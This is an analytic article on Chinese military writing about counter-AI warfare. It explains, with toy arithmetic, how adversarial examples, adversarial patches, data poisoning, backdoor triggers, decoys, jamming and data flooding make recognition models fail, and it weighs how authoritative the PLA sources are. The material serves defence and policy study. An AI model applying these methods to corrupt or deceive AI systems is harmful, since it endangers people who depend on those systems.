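# Chinese military writing on adversarial vulnerability in intelligentized warfare

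## Intelligentized warfare and the ways an AI system can be made to fail

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Since about 2017, its officers and scholars have written a great deal about intelligentized warfare (智能化战争, *zhinenghua zhanzheng*), in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to find targets, weigh plans and steer weapons. Some of this writing discusses how to deceive, corrupt or cut off an enemy's AI, and how to stop an enemy from doing the same to China's. Adversarial vulnerability means that an opponent who can reach a system's inputs, training data, software, links or computers can make it go wrong. Operations that exploit this weakness are called counter-AI warfare.

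### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, describes how PLA theorists divide the history of modern war into successive stages. In their account, mechanized warfare, the main form of war for most of the twentieth century, replaced human strength with machines. Success depended on the range and mobility of tanks, ships and aircraft and the destructive power of their ammunition. From the 1990s, informatized warfare connected these platforms through networks, and collecting information and denying it to the enemy became the key to winning. Intelligentized warfare continues the process with AI and autonomous machines.

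*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), describes each stage as building on the earlier ones without replacing them. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in quantity. Informatization connects them and collects their data, eventually producing so much that commanders need AI to manage it and to speed up their decisions. An AI system that recommends targets therefore still depends on a network, which in turn depends on radars, aircraft and electric power. The system has all the weaknesses of these older layers, plus some of its own.

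The vocabulary became official in two steps. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Party's 19th congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The name of the new form of war followed in July 2019, when the State Council Information Office's defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that war was evolving towards the informatized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* notes that the Chinese word behind "intelligent" is 智能化, so "intelligent" and "intelligentized" warfare are two translations of the same term.

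The previous white paper, from 2015, did not use the phrase. The Japanese defence analyst Iida 飯田 (2020) compared the two papers in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (the military impact of AI as the PLA sees it). In 2015 the government had built its military strategy around "informatized local wars", and it began to look past them only in 2019. The 2019 paper acknowledged that the PLA had not finished mechanizing and urgently needed to improve its informatization. Intelligentized warfare thus entered official language as a forecast, while the army was still working through these two earlier stages.

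The 14th Five-Year Plan then directed the military to speed up all three together. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes that instruction and notes that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. It adds that definitions of the term "remain purposefully vague".

Individual officers have filled the gap with their own definitions, which Iida 飯田 collected. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University defined intelligentized warfare as war that relies mainly on AI technology and methods, and grouped it with the upheavals brought by gunpowder and the steam engine. Li Minghai, at the same university, defined it as an integrated war on land, at sea, in the air, in space, across the electromagnetic spectrum, in cyberspace and in the mind, fought with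 intelligent weapons connected by an "internet of things". Other writers deny a sharp break. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry Academy called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering wrote that wars with AI are informatized wars because AI is a branch of information technology, but that AI could still cause a revolution as large as the one nuclear weapons caused, depending on how far the technology develops.

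The disagreement has practical consequences. Commanders who regard AI as more information technology can leave attacks on it to their existing electronic-warfare and cyber units, while those who expect a break with earlier warfare have a reason to build something new.

### Five points of attack

Chinese writers often say that intelligentized warfare needs data, algorithms and computing power. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that 31 of 52 articles discussed at least one of the three. Li Dapeng likened algorithms to intelligence, computing power to speed and data to resources. An army's heavy dependence on all three also makes them worth attacking, and some of the same writers predict operations to falsify an enemy's data, tamper with its programs or deprive it of computing power.

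Splitting data into two targets and adding the links between machines gives five points of attack. A hypothetical reconnaissance drone that searches for vehicles and reports to a command post can serve as an example.

- **Sensor input** is whatever the drone's camera or radar takes in at the moment of use.
- **Training data** are the examples from which engineers built the recognition software, perhaps years earlier.
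- **The model** is the software that came out of that process, in essence a long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into a label or a recommendation.
- **Communication links** carry pictures back and orders forward.
- **Computing hardware** covers the chips and servers on which the model runs, and the power supply behind them.

An enemy who wants the drone to miss a column of trucks could therefore disguise the trucks, slip mislabelled pictures into the training set, alter the weights, jam the radio or bomb the computing centre. Only bombing is a hard kill, the military term for physical destruction. The other methods are soft kills, which disable a system by deception, jamming or corruption and leave the equipment intact.

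Chinese writers have already published concerns about most of these points. In the material Wang and colleagues reviewed, PLA-affiliated authors wrote about hidden faults in AI software, malicious code, fake signals and attacks on computing centres and power plants. Much of their concern was about what an adversary might do to the PLA.

### How a tiny change flips a label

The adversarial example is the attack that least resembles older forms of warfare. It is an input altered to make a model produce the wrong output, often through a change that a person would ignore. Even the simplest possible detector can show why such inputs exist.

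Suppose the drone's image consists of *n* pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The detector multiplies each brightness *x* by a fixed weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A score above zero produces the label "vehicle", and a score below zero the label "no vehicle". The distance from zero is the margin.

Now let an attacker change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount ε. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by ε and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by ε. Every pixel then takes away ε times the size of its weight, and the score moves by

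ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

No other set of changes within the limit can move it further. (Pixels that are already fully black or white leave the attacker a little less room.)

If a detector's absolute weights sum to 100 and ε is 0.01, the largest possible shift in its score is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. A picture of a truck that scored 0.8, on the correct side of zero, would then score −0.2, and the label would flip to "no vehicle". On an ordinary grey scale of 256 levels, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half levels, which few people would notice.

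The attack is powerful because it changes many inputs at once. Suppose 10,000 pixels each have a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, so that the absolute values of the weights sum to 100. If ε is 0.01, changing one pixel by ε moves the score by only 0.0001, but changing every pixel in its harmful direction moves it by 1.0. Random noise of the same size has little effect because the changes mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, the score typically shifts by only about 0.01, a hundredth of the attack's effect. A detector can therefore cope very well with a noisy sensor and still fail against a deliberate disturbance that is no larger.

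Detectors in actual use are deep neural networks, which do much more than add up weighted pixels. But for small changes to any one image, they behave roughly like a weighted sum, so an attacker can use the same arithmetic to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

The attacker needs to know the weights, or at least their signs. This knowledge could come from a captured copy of the system, from a substitute model that behaves similarly, or from watching how the real one responds to many test inputs. The attacker also needs a way to set the pixels, which is harder in war because the attacker doesn't control the enemy's camera. An army can, however, alter the scene in front of the camera. It might paint a pattern on the truck's roof that covers 100 of the 10,000 pixels. If the paint changes each of these by the full range from 0 to 1, in the right direction, the shift is 100 × 0.01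 × 1 = 1.0, the same as before. Anyone could see such a patch, but they would still recognize the truck. To be useful, the patch would also have to work from different heights and angles and in changing light, which is much harder than working on a single stored picture.

### Poisoning, backdoors, decoys and jamming

An adversarial example alters the detector's input, whereas data poisoning alters the data from which engineers build the detector. Suppose they set the dividing line at zero, halfway between the average score of vehicle pictures, which is 2, and that of pictures of empty ground, which is −2. An attacker then secretly adds pictures that score 8 and are labeled "empty", until they make up a fifth of the "empty" set. The average for that set rises to zero, and the dividing line moves to 1. The truck that scored 0.8 now counts as empty ground, although nobody has altered the truck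 or its picture.

Ordinary tests may reveal this blunt kind of poisoning, because the finished detector does badly on them. A backdoor is a hidden fault designed to pass such tests by appearing only when a chosen trigger is present. In the toy detector, it could be a weight of −2 on an input that is zero in every normal picture, so the test results are still perfect. When the attacker later displays a marking that sets this input to 1, the truck's score falls from 0.8 to −1.2. Poisoned data are one way to plant a backdoor, but a supplier, insider or intruder who can edit the weights can plant one directly.

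Physical decoys are far older than AI. An inflatable tank with a heater inside gives an infrared camera the shape and warmth of a real tank. The sensor records correctly and the model's label is reasonable, but the error lies in the assumption that anything with this shape and temperature must be a tank. A good decoy also deceives people, which most adversarial examples do not, so a glance at the original picture may be enough for a person to catch an adversarial example, while a second kind of sensor may expose the inflatable tank.

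In its basic form, jamming floods a receiver with energy on its own frequencies until the real signal is lost in the noise. The jammer needs to know the frequencies but nothing about the model. The target may be a sensor, such as a radar, or the link between a drone and its operator. A more ambitious attacker uses deception, sending false signals instead of noise to try to steer the machine. One Chinese writer, cited by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, gave as an early case a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, dated to December 2017, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones. The writer called this a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain". The phrase overstates the case, because electronic warfare can take over a drone that has no AI in it. Chinese authors often stretch the vocabulary of intelligentized warfare to cover older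 techniques, so it is worth checking which of the five points each attack would affect.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | What the defender is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input, by a designed pattern | During use | Nothing, or an odd marking; the label looks normal |
| Data poisoning | The training data | Before use | Perhaps weak test results |
| Backdoor | The model, directly or through its data | Before use, with a trigger later | Nothing until the trigger appears |
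| Physical decoy | The scene in front of the sensor | During use | A convincing target |
| Jamming | The signal reaching a sensor or link | During use | Noise, gaps or lost contact |

The last column has consequences for command, because jamming and deception push the design of a force in opposite directions. Operators usually notice when a link is jammed, and because they lose contact with the machine, the natural response is to build one that can operate without them. Deception leaves the link working but corrupts the information it carries, so the natural response is to rely on a person who doubts what the screen shows.

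### The OODA loop and the place of the human

Chinese writers usually discuss speed in terms of the American strategist John Boyd's OODA loop. Each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides, acts and then starts again. The faster side forces the other to react to a situation that has already changed. In the Chinese account that Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe, informatized warfare sped up the transmission of information. Intelligentized warfare is supposed to speed up the entire loop, and some authors expect decision times to fall from seconds to milliseconds or less.

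Deception affects the early steps of the observe-orient-decide-act loop. A decoy or an adversarial example corrupts observation, and a poisoned model corrupts orientation. The remaining steps may then work correctly and still lead to the wrong action. The faster they run, the less time anyone has to check the first step.

How much a person can do about this depends on how much authority the designers have left to people. Three terms, common in Western debate, describe the options. With a human *in* the loop, the machine may not act until a person approves each action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. A decision support system gives a commander assessments, targets or plans, and leaves the formal decision to the commander. False information can still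 lead that commander to approve a strike, even though this arrangement is the safest on paper, because having the authority to decide doesn't ensure that a person knows the true situation.

One army can also use all of these arrangements at once. Iida 飯田 reports that in 2019 Yuan Yi and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest institute for military research, argued for dividing authority between people and machines by level of war. Machines would command tactical tasks such as air defence, missile defence and network defence, where human reactions are too slow, except in politically sensitive or unusually complicated operations. The group expected command to pass partly to machines in campaign planning. Only people would control weapons of mass destruction and decide when to begin and end a war. An author can therefore insist on human command and favour autonomous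 weapons in the same article, so a quotation about "human control" means little unless the reader knows which level of war it refers to.

### Which Chinese texts carry authority

Yuan's article appeared in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. It is an argument by researchers at a senior institute, and no unit is obliged to follow it. The weight such a text deserves depends on where it stands among the other kinds of Chinese military writing.

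The regulations and guidelines that the Central Military Commission issues to the forces rank highest. They are binding, but outsiders can hardly ever read them. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes the most important recent case. On 13 November 2020 the Commission issued trial guidelines on joint operations, which it justified partly by the faster development of precise, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned weapons. The PLA has never released the full text. Any binding Chinese doctrine on attacks against AI would be in a document of this kind.

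The textbooks of the Academy of Military Sciences and the National Defense University rank below the regulations. They teach officers how to think about war and serve commanders as reference works, but they do not give orders. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*. Morris considers the Academy's 2013 edition the most authoritative available and finds that the university's 2020 edition mostly repeats earlier thinking. The *Science of Campaigns* of 2006 is still the standard work on conducting campaigns. The 2013 strategy text explains informatized warfare and came out six years before the white paper that named intelligentized warfare. The campaign text predates the discussion of military AI.

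The Academy's journal *China Military Science* is a step less authoritative. Its articles are individual scholarship, though well-placed people write them for a professional readership. Morris calls it and *Military Art*, another Academy journal, arguably the most authoritative periodicals in the field, and adds that *China Military Science* appears to have stopped public access.

The authority of *PLA Daily* is more mixed. The country's highest military body owns the paper, and its news pages announce decisions. Its theory pages carry signed articles by officers and academics who disagree with one another, for instance on whether machines will replace commanders, so these articles cannot all be statements of policy. Publication there shows that an idea is respectable, and perhaps that someone senior wants it discussed publicly.

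Technical papers are the least authoritative sources, since an engineer who publishes a method for spotting false radar signals doesn't commit the PLA to anything. On this subject, though, they can be more informative than any of the more authoritative sources, because they show which problems researchers are paid to work on and how far they have got. White papers and leaders' speeches carry great political weight but contain almost nothing about how a unit would fight. In a separate study of Chinese views on AI, CSET calls high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice" and recommends reading officers and engineers alongside them.

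Military dictionaries are among the most important sources because they fix what words mean in orders and teaching. In November 2026, *PLA Daily* reported that a new edition of the official terminology, the *Junyu* (《军语》), had been issued to the whole force. According to Kang 康 and Jia 贾 (2026), in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* (new words and meanings that reflect a focus on preparing for war), more than 80 per cent of the content has changed since the previous edition of 2011. They list "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology" among the first-time entries, but do not define them. They do not mention intelligentized warfare, counter-AI operations, data poisoning or adversarial examples. An expert from the Academy of Military Sciences who helped compile the dictionary told them that it meets the basic needs of joint operations under future "informatized conditions".

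That choice of words is suggestive, seven years after the white paper, but a short news story is weak evidence. The dictionary has so much revised material that it could well contain an entry on intelligentized warfare that the reporters had no reason to mention. The report does establish that the PLA now has an official definition of at least one kind of AI-related attack, by swarms of unmanned machines, and has not publicly announced one for attacks on AI itself.

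The word "doctrine" in foreign writing about the PLA needs care because analysts cannot read the binding texts and fall back on newspaper essays or on textbooks from before the reorganisation of 2015 and 2016. A claim about "PLA doctrine" may well rest on a book from 2006 or on one colonel's article. Access has also been shrinking. Morris describes rules of February 2025 that restrict online military information, and the earlier closing of the air force and navy newspapers to outside readers. Chinese officers told Morris at an unofficial dialogue that no new edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* was coming. Morris is arguing for a publicly funded American translation service and so has a reason to emphasise the scarcity, but the sources' publication dates are independent evidence of it.

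### What the outside surveys can and cannot show

One answer to this problem is to read many lesser texts together. For their CNA study, Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched six outlets for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and used 52 articles published from 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's speech to the congress, to 1 December 2020. *PLA Daily* supplied 69 per cent of the articles, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter.

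Such a sample shows the range of opinion well. It establishes, for example, that Chinese authors disagree about human control and that vulnerability was already a topic before 2021. It is much weaker evidence of how common an opinion is in the PLA. 34 of the 52 articles discuss teams of humans and machines, but that count reflects what editors printed, and it has no margin of error because nobody drew the articles at random. The search would also have missed a paper on radar jamming that never used the word "intelligentization," however relevant it was to defeating an AI system. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the articles may not represent official policy and that newspaper authors tend to pass quickly over technical difficulties.

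The RAND study by Wang and colleagues goes further into technical work. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. They selected 16 journals by snowballing (following one relevant publication to the next) and searched the news by keyword. They also reviewed the publications of one college at the National University of Defense Technology. For many articles they had only the abstract, and the publications were too recent to judge their importance by citation counts.

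Their main finding is that Chinese military AI research concentrates on the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The choice of journals affects this finding, because the list includes *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Modern Defense Technology* and *Acta Armamentarii*, a journal of weapons engineering, and researchers who publish there will naturally write about weapons. The study is more reliable as evidence that particular work exists. It shows that someone at a PLA institute published a framework for rating the vulnerability of the army's AI systems, though it cannot show whether any unit uses the framework.

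The two surveys also do not establish a trend, because one consists mostly of newspaper essays, the other draws heavily on engineering journals, and neither covers 2021 to 2023. CSET's *Roadblocks* study, which covers 59 articles, has similar limits. The RAND researchers were able to compare the technical literature with news reports from the same months. They found both papers on AI in logistics and accounts of units using it, but for the faster OODA loop assumed in much of the theory, they found conceptual discussion and no concrete application.

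## Deceiving sensors and poisoning data

In May 2025, *PLA Daily* ran an article on defeating an enemy's AI, in its series on intelligentized warfare. The article divided the enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommended attacking all three at once. These details come from an English-language report, *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, which the American defence news site Defense One published in November 2025. The Chinese original is most likely "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare", a 20 May essay by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, describe that essay as a call to disrupt an opponent's algorithms and decision loops as well as to adopt AI, because opponents such as the United States will depend heavily on AI.

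The article combines false data with crafted inputs that exploit weak spots in the algorithms, and with strikes and electromagnetic noise against the computers. A plausible reason is that each part of an AI system can compensate for failures in the others. An enemy that suspects its data can check them against other sources, but only if it has spare computing power and working software.

Defense One concludes that the PLA treats enemy AI as a set of targets "and assigns work to hit each part", but an essay in a newspaper series doesn't show that the PLA has assigned this work. Units practising these attacks would be better evidence, but the drills that Defense One describes all involve decoys, which target only the data part.

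The scheme's data category covers altering a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, using decoys, flooding the enemy's collection with junk data, and placing corrupted samples in training sets. The first three methods act on the enemy's sensors from outside. Corrupting a training set requires getting something into the enemy's development process, and the Chinese proposals for this go well beyond anything the PLA has visibly practised.

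### Changing a vehicle's signature

A signature is the pattern an object produces in a particular sensor, such as its shape and colour in a camera, its warm and cool patches in an infrared imager, or its echo in a radar. According to Defense One, the scheme would use coatings and emitters to make one type of vehicle resemble another, down to the vibration of its engine. The purpose is to make the enemy's recognition software mislabel the vehicle, which is often easier than hiding it altogether.

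Radar shows why. Engineers express the strength of an echo as an equivalent area, the radar cross-section. Other things being equal, the range at which a radar can detect an object grows only with the fourth root of that area. A coating that absorbs 90 per cent of the energy therefore still leaves the radar with about 56 per cent of its former range. Making an object look bigger is much cheaper. A corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles, sends a radar pulse straight back to where it came from. If the plates are triangles with inner edges of length *a*, and the radar has wavelength *λ*, the largest cross-section is

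σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ².

With edges of 30 centimetres and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, this comes to about 38 square metres, for an object a soldier can carry under one arm. Doubling the edge length multiplies the figure by sixteen, to roughly 600 square metres.

But brightness alone won't fool a good classifier. An imaging radar also records how the echo spreads across the vehicle, and a running engine shakes the bodywork enough to make the returning signal flutter faintly. The proposal to imitate engine vibration is presumably meant to reproduce this sort of detail. A disguise has to reproduce every feature that the enemy's software checks, and the features have to agree with one another, because a lorry with the heat of a tank engine but no tracks in the mud behind it may look stranger than an undisguised tank.

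The attacker can do all of this with access only to its own vehicles, not to the enemy's computers. It does need to know which sensors the enemy uses and roughly what they detect, and an adversarial pattern also requires knowledge of the model. The effect begins when a sensor observes the vehicle and ends when the disguise is removed. A sensor that works in another part of the spectrum can defeat the disguise. Longer observation can too, because a disguise that is convincing from one angle at noon may fail from another at dusk, when the paint cools at a different rate from the metal beneath it.

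Chinese companies already sell such equipment. Defense One found Huaqin Technology marketing camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors at once, and Yangzhou Spark offering stealth coatings, radar reflectors and devices that simulate signatures. The advertisements show that the materials exist, but not that any PLA unit has tried them against recognition software.

### Decoys and the guns at Zhurihe

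Defense One's main example of decoy use is a night exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert. Blue Force, which normally plays the enemy in Chinese exercises, opened with a strike meant to destroy Red Force's artillery. The strike seemed to succeed, with smoke rising from one "destroyed" battery after another. As Blue began to move its guns, the usual precaution against return fire, exercise control called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

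The Red commander explained afterwards that Red had scattered decoy guns over the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that reproduced the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked out these decoys, and Blue fired at them. This revealed the positions of Blue's guns, because a shell follows a predictable arc and a radar that tracks part of its flight can work back to the gun. Revealing those positions probably did Blue more damage than wasting the ammunition.

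Defense One does not give the date of the exercise or the number of decoys, or identify the Chinese report behind the story. It is also not clear what the AI did. "AI-assisted" could mean that software chose the targets, or only that it sorted pictures for officers who then chose badly. To find out whether the software made Blue easier to fool, the organisers would have had to run the same strike again with officers working from the raw pictures, and there is no sign that they did. Umpires at exercise control decided the losses, so the losses depend on their assumptions about how quickly Red could locate and hit a gun.

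A hypothetical example, with numbers not taken from any Chinese source, shows how decoys can mislead a fairly good detector. Red has 10 guns and sets out 40 decoys. Blue's software flags 9 of the guns (90 per cent) and 20 of the decoys (50 per cent), so only 9 of the 29 targets on Blue's list are real.

In general, if the software flags a share *p* of *G* guns and a share *q* of *D* decoys, the share of real guns on the list is

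pG / (pG + qD),

here 9/29, or 31 per cent. If Blue can afford only 10 strikes and picks among the flags at random, it can expect to hit about 3 guns. If it attacks everything on the list, it fires on 29 targets instead of 9, and Red gets more than three times as many chances to trace the shots.

The formula also shows that Blue gains more here from flagging fewer decoys than from detecting more guns. If its engineers raise detection of real guns from 90 to 100 per cent, the list holds 10 guns and 20 decoys, and the share of real ones rises only to 33 per cent. If they instead leave gun detection alone and cut the flagging of decoys from 50 to 10 per cent, the list holds 9 guns and 4 decoys, and the share rises to 69 per cent. A laboratory that promotes its software by how many vehicles it finds may therefore be measuring the wrong thing for a battlefield with many decoys.

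A second sensor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose Blue adds one with the same rates and strikes only where both agree. If their errors are independent, the list falls to about 8 guns and 10 decoys, and the share of real guns rises to 45 per cent. But a decoy with a heater inside and a reflector on top can fool the infrared imager and the radar together, and the second sensor then makes Blue more confident without giving it new information. Red's "stand-ins" look like an attempt to do this, since a gun with troops and vehicles around it is more believable than a gun alone. So do the full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts that a company called JX Gauss sells, according to Defense One.

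An attacker using decoys needs access only to ground that the defender watches. Decoys work at once and keep working until someone inspects them closely or notices that, unlike real guns, they never move, fire or take deliveries of ammunition. Time is therefore the defender's best resource, and an army that tries to shorten its decision cycle to seconds gives up most of it.

In Defense One's other two cases, the PLA is instead learning to see through deception by others. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so pilots had to tell decoys from genuine targets. Defense One presents the drill as counter-AI ideas in action, but it describes a test of pilots, mentions no recognition software and reports no score. An air force with no interest in AI would also have good reason to hold this drill.

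The third case is a 2024 study that sets out a framework for unmanned underwater vehicles to detect and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a surface ship. These decoys make noises or return echoes that resemble the ship's. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a vehicle that meets a decoy usually cannot send its recording back for analysis and has to distinguish the ship from the decoy by itself. Because the decoy could fool the machine itself, the study is more relevant to AI than the drone drill. However, the framework is only a design, and Defense One mentions no trial at sea. Defense One also reports Chinese studies of air defence against very low-flying aircraft that treat decoys, deceptive signatures and AI-aided recognition as parts of one problem.

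Only Zhurihe, then, has the PLA practising deception against an opponent with AI, and that is the case with the thinnest documentation.

### From cooking stoves to machines

Chinese officers don't present these methods as new. In *警惕作战筹划中的"数据风险"* (beware of "data risks" in planning operations), a *PLA Daily* essay of 1 April 2021, Xu Zhengzhong 许正忠 and Shi Wenli 史文丽 (2021) took the Normandy landings as their model of what they called data deception. They wrote that the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent over Normandy, bombed two targets around Calais for every one in Normandy, and dropped two tons of bombs there for every ton on Normandy. The figures misled the Germans, and even Rommel failed to predict where the landing would come.

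The ratio is a neat example because every individual report was true. The aircraft really flew and the bombs really fell. What was false was the inference from the totals. Consider a German analyst, or a program, that starts with no preference and takes each two-to-one ratio as making Calais twice as likely as Normandy. One ratio puts the probability of Calais at two thirds. If the analyst treats flights, targets and tonnage as three independent signs, the odds multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. But they were not independent, since the same planners had set all three. More data of the same kind would only have made the analyst surer of the wrong answer. (The Allies also used double agents and an imaginary army group, so the ratios cannot take all the credit.)

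Xu and Shi's second example dates from the fourth century BC, when the strategist Sun Bin marched an army from the state of Qi into Wei. He had his troops build cooking stoves for 100,000 men on one day, 50,000 the next and 30,000 the day after. The Wei general Pang Juan concluded that more than half of the Qi army had deserted, gave chase and died in an ambush at Maling. In Xu and Shi's reading, Pang Juan mistook a small sample for the whole picture and should also have counted soldiers, equipment, grain, horses and footprints. The modern equivalent is to use more sensors of different kinds, because five consistent signs are harder to fake than one.

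From these cases, Xu and Shi predict that as unmanned weapons learn from data, choose targets and strike by themselves, deception through data will become fiercer, occur in peace as well as war, and spread from people deceiving people to machines deceiving machines. They warn that intelligent weapons can easily become "infected" with bad data that an enemy releases on purpose, and then behave unintelligently. They also want the PLA to make and use bad data to hide its intentions and disrupt the enemy's decisions.

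On the same newspaper page, Zhao Xiangang 赵先刚 urged officers to collect an opponent's weaknesses systematically in a "vulnerability library", as a basis for new tactics and weapons. Zhao was writing about armies and networks in general. The 2025 scheme does much the same for AI, grouping weaknesses mainly under data, algorithms and computing power.

The stratagem tradition makes the deception half of the Chinese proposals credible, since armies have practiced deception for millennia and know how to train for it. It also blurs the difference between deceiving a weapon's sensors and poisoning the data it learns from. When Xu and Shi list ways an enemy might infect an intelligent weapon, they name sudden troop movements, false targets and imaginary deployments. All of these change what a sensor records when the weapon is used. The list doesn't show how false data would reach the examples from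 which the weapon learned. Mistaking a dummy for a tank doesn't alter that training, so the weapon will still work against the next real tank.

### Flooding the collectors

Junk data does harm through its volume. Xu and Shi define bad data broadly, as anything incomplete, wrongly entered, badly formatted, duplicated, out of date or inaccurate, and they think an enemy can very easily produce useless, stale and repeated data. They quote an American review of the Iraq war which found that intelligence agencies at every level were swamped with information of no use to their task. The agencies had caused this overload themselves by collecting so much, and an adversary only has to add to it.

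Suppose, as another invented case, that a command post can check 100 reports an hour and normally receives 50, all genuine. An attacker adds 450 false reports an hour without hiding or altering any of the genuine ones. If the staff cannot tell the two apart and check reports at random, they get through a fifth of the total and can expect to reach only 10 of the 50 genuine reports.

Filtering software restores much of the loss. If it removes 90 per cent of the junk and wrongly discards 10 per cent of the genuine reports, the staff receive 45 false reports and 45 genuine ones, and can check them all. But five genuine reports are lost unseen, and half of what remains is still false. The attacker does best to send fewer but better fakes, because duplicates and stale reports are the easiest to screen out. A false report good enough to pass the filter acts as a decoy in the form of text or radio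 waves.

Flooding requires a channel that the enemy monitors, such as a radio band, airspace under radar watch or a public website that its software reads. It takes effect once the volume exceeds what the enemy can process, and the effect fades once the flood stops and staff have cleared the backlog. The defence is to rank sources by how trustworthy they are and read the best ones first. A flood is also conspicuous, because an enemy who suddenly receives ten times the usual number of reports knows that something is going on and may guess that the attacker wants to cover a particular movement at a particular time.

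### Corrupting what the enemy learns from

Data poisoning lasts longer than deceiving a sensor and is harder to notice. A *PLA Daily* article of 7 May 2020 on the risks of military AI (PLA Daily (2020)) gave a reason to expect such attacks, arguing that war is competitive, that breaking into a potential enemy's systems is normal, and that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when the data are toxic. The writer was concerned with the reliability of AI in general and did not explain how to carry out an attack. By 2024 the vocabulary had become more technical. Defense One cites a study from that year in which PLA researchers listed data pollution and backdoor insertion among the soft-kill techniques against AI. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* also recommends the technique to the United States, and a Taiwanese navy journal recommends it to Taiwan.

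The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on pictures but not the pictures themselves. An attacker can do this through the people who attach the labels, often thousands of them at a contractor, or through the public photograph collections that engineers may start from, which anyone can add to. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that an attacker can also tamper with a pre-trained model, which engineers download and adapt instead of building their own, or with a store of documents that a finished system consults when it answers a question. Hershkovitz's summary points out that the victims in all of these cases may never see the manipulated material but encounter its effects later, in a search result or a recommendation.

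Poisoning data requires a different kind of access than using decoys. The attacker has to reach a supplier, a public source that the enemy trusts, or the enemy's own files before the engineers finish building the model. The effect appears when the new model enters service, perhaps years later. If the attacker has planted a backdoor, the effect appears only when the model encounters the trigger. Defenders can record where every item of data came from, test each new model on examples they have checked by hand, and compare models trained on different sources, but none of these measures is certain to expose a backdoor.

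### Whether poisoning can work during a war

A patient intelligence service might well manage this in peacetime, but it is much less clear that an army could do it to an opponent it is already fighting. In the *Lawfare* article *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) observe that the growth of AI analysis "opens the door to data corruption as a military strategy". They point to the spread of decision support systems. The American military uses one, the Maven Smart System, for tasks that include targeting in the conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting others for uses ranging from logistics to cyber operations. Iran has also reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

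When more systems depend on data, an attacker has more targets. Whether an attack would succeed depends on how the enemy uses the data it gathers in combat. For a false picture to change a recognition model, the enemy has to collect it, keep it, label it wrongly, train on it, and send the updated model to its forces before the war ends. A model that the enemy stopped training before the war will misread decoys but won't learn from them. If a force takes two weeks to label new pictures and updates its models once a month, a false picture would take about two to six weeks to affect them.

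Dilution is a further obstacle to poisoning. In the earlier toy detector, poisoned pictures with a score of 8 hid a truck with a score of 0.8 because they made up a fifth of the "empty ground" set. If their share is *f*, the set's average score becomes −2 + 10*f* and the dividing line moves from 0 to 5*f*. Suppose the enemy has 990,000 clean pictures of empty ground from before the war and collects another 10,000 during it, 2,000 of which the attacker has corrupted. If the engineers train on all of them, *f* is 0.002 and the line moves to 0.01, which has almost no effect. If they hurry to adapt to the new battlefield and set the line from the new pictures alone, *f* is 0.2, the line moves to 1, and the detector misses the truck.

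Models that an army retrains quickly on data from the latest fighting are therefore the easiest to poison. But armies have strong reasons to retrain quickly, because a model becomes outdated when the enemy repaints its vehicles or introduces a new type. If an army refuses to update a model, the model is safe from wartime poisoning but performs steadily worse.

The attacker still has to get the data mislabelled, and it does not control the people or software that label it. Decoys could cause the mislabelling without any access to the enemy's computers. At Zhurihe, Blue saw smoke rise after striking batteries that did not exist. In a real war, a force in Blue's position might well have recorded those strikes as confirmed kills and filed the pictures as examples of enemy guns. A model trained on enough of these pictures would get worse at rejecting decoys. If the share of decoys it mistook for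 guns rose from 50 to 80 per cent, the target list in the earlier example would grow to 41, still with only 9 real guns.

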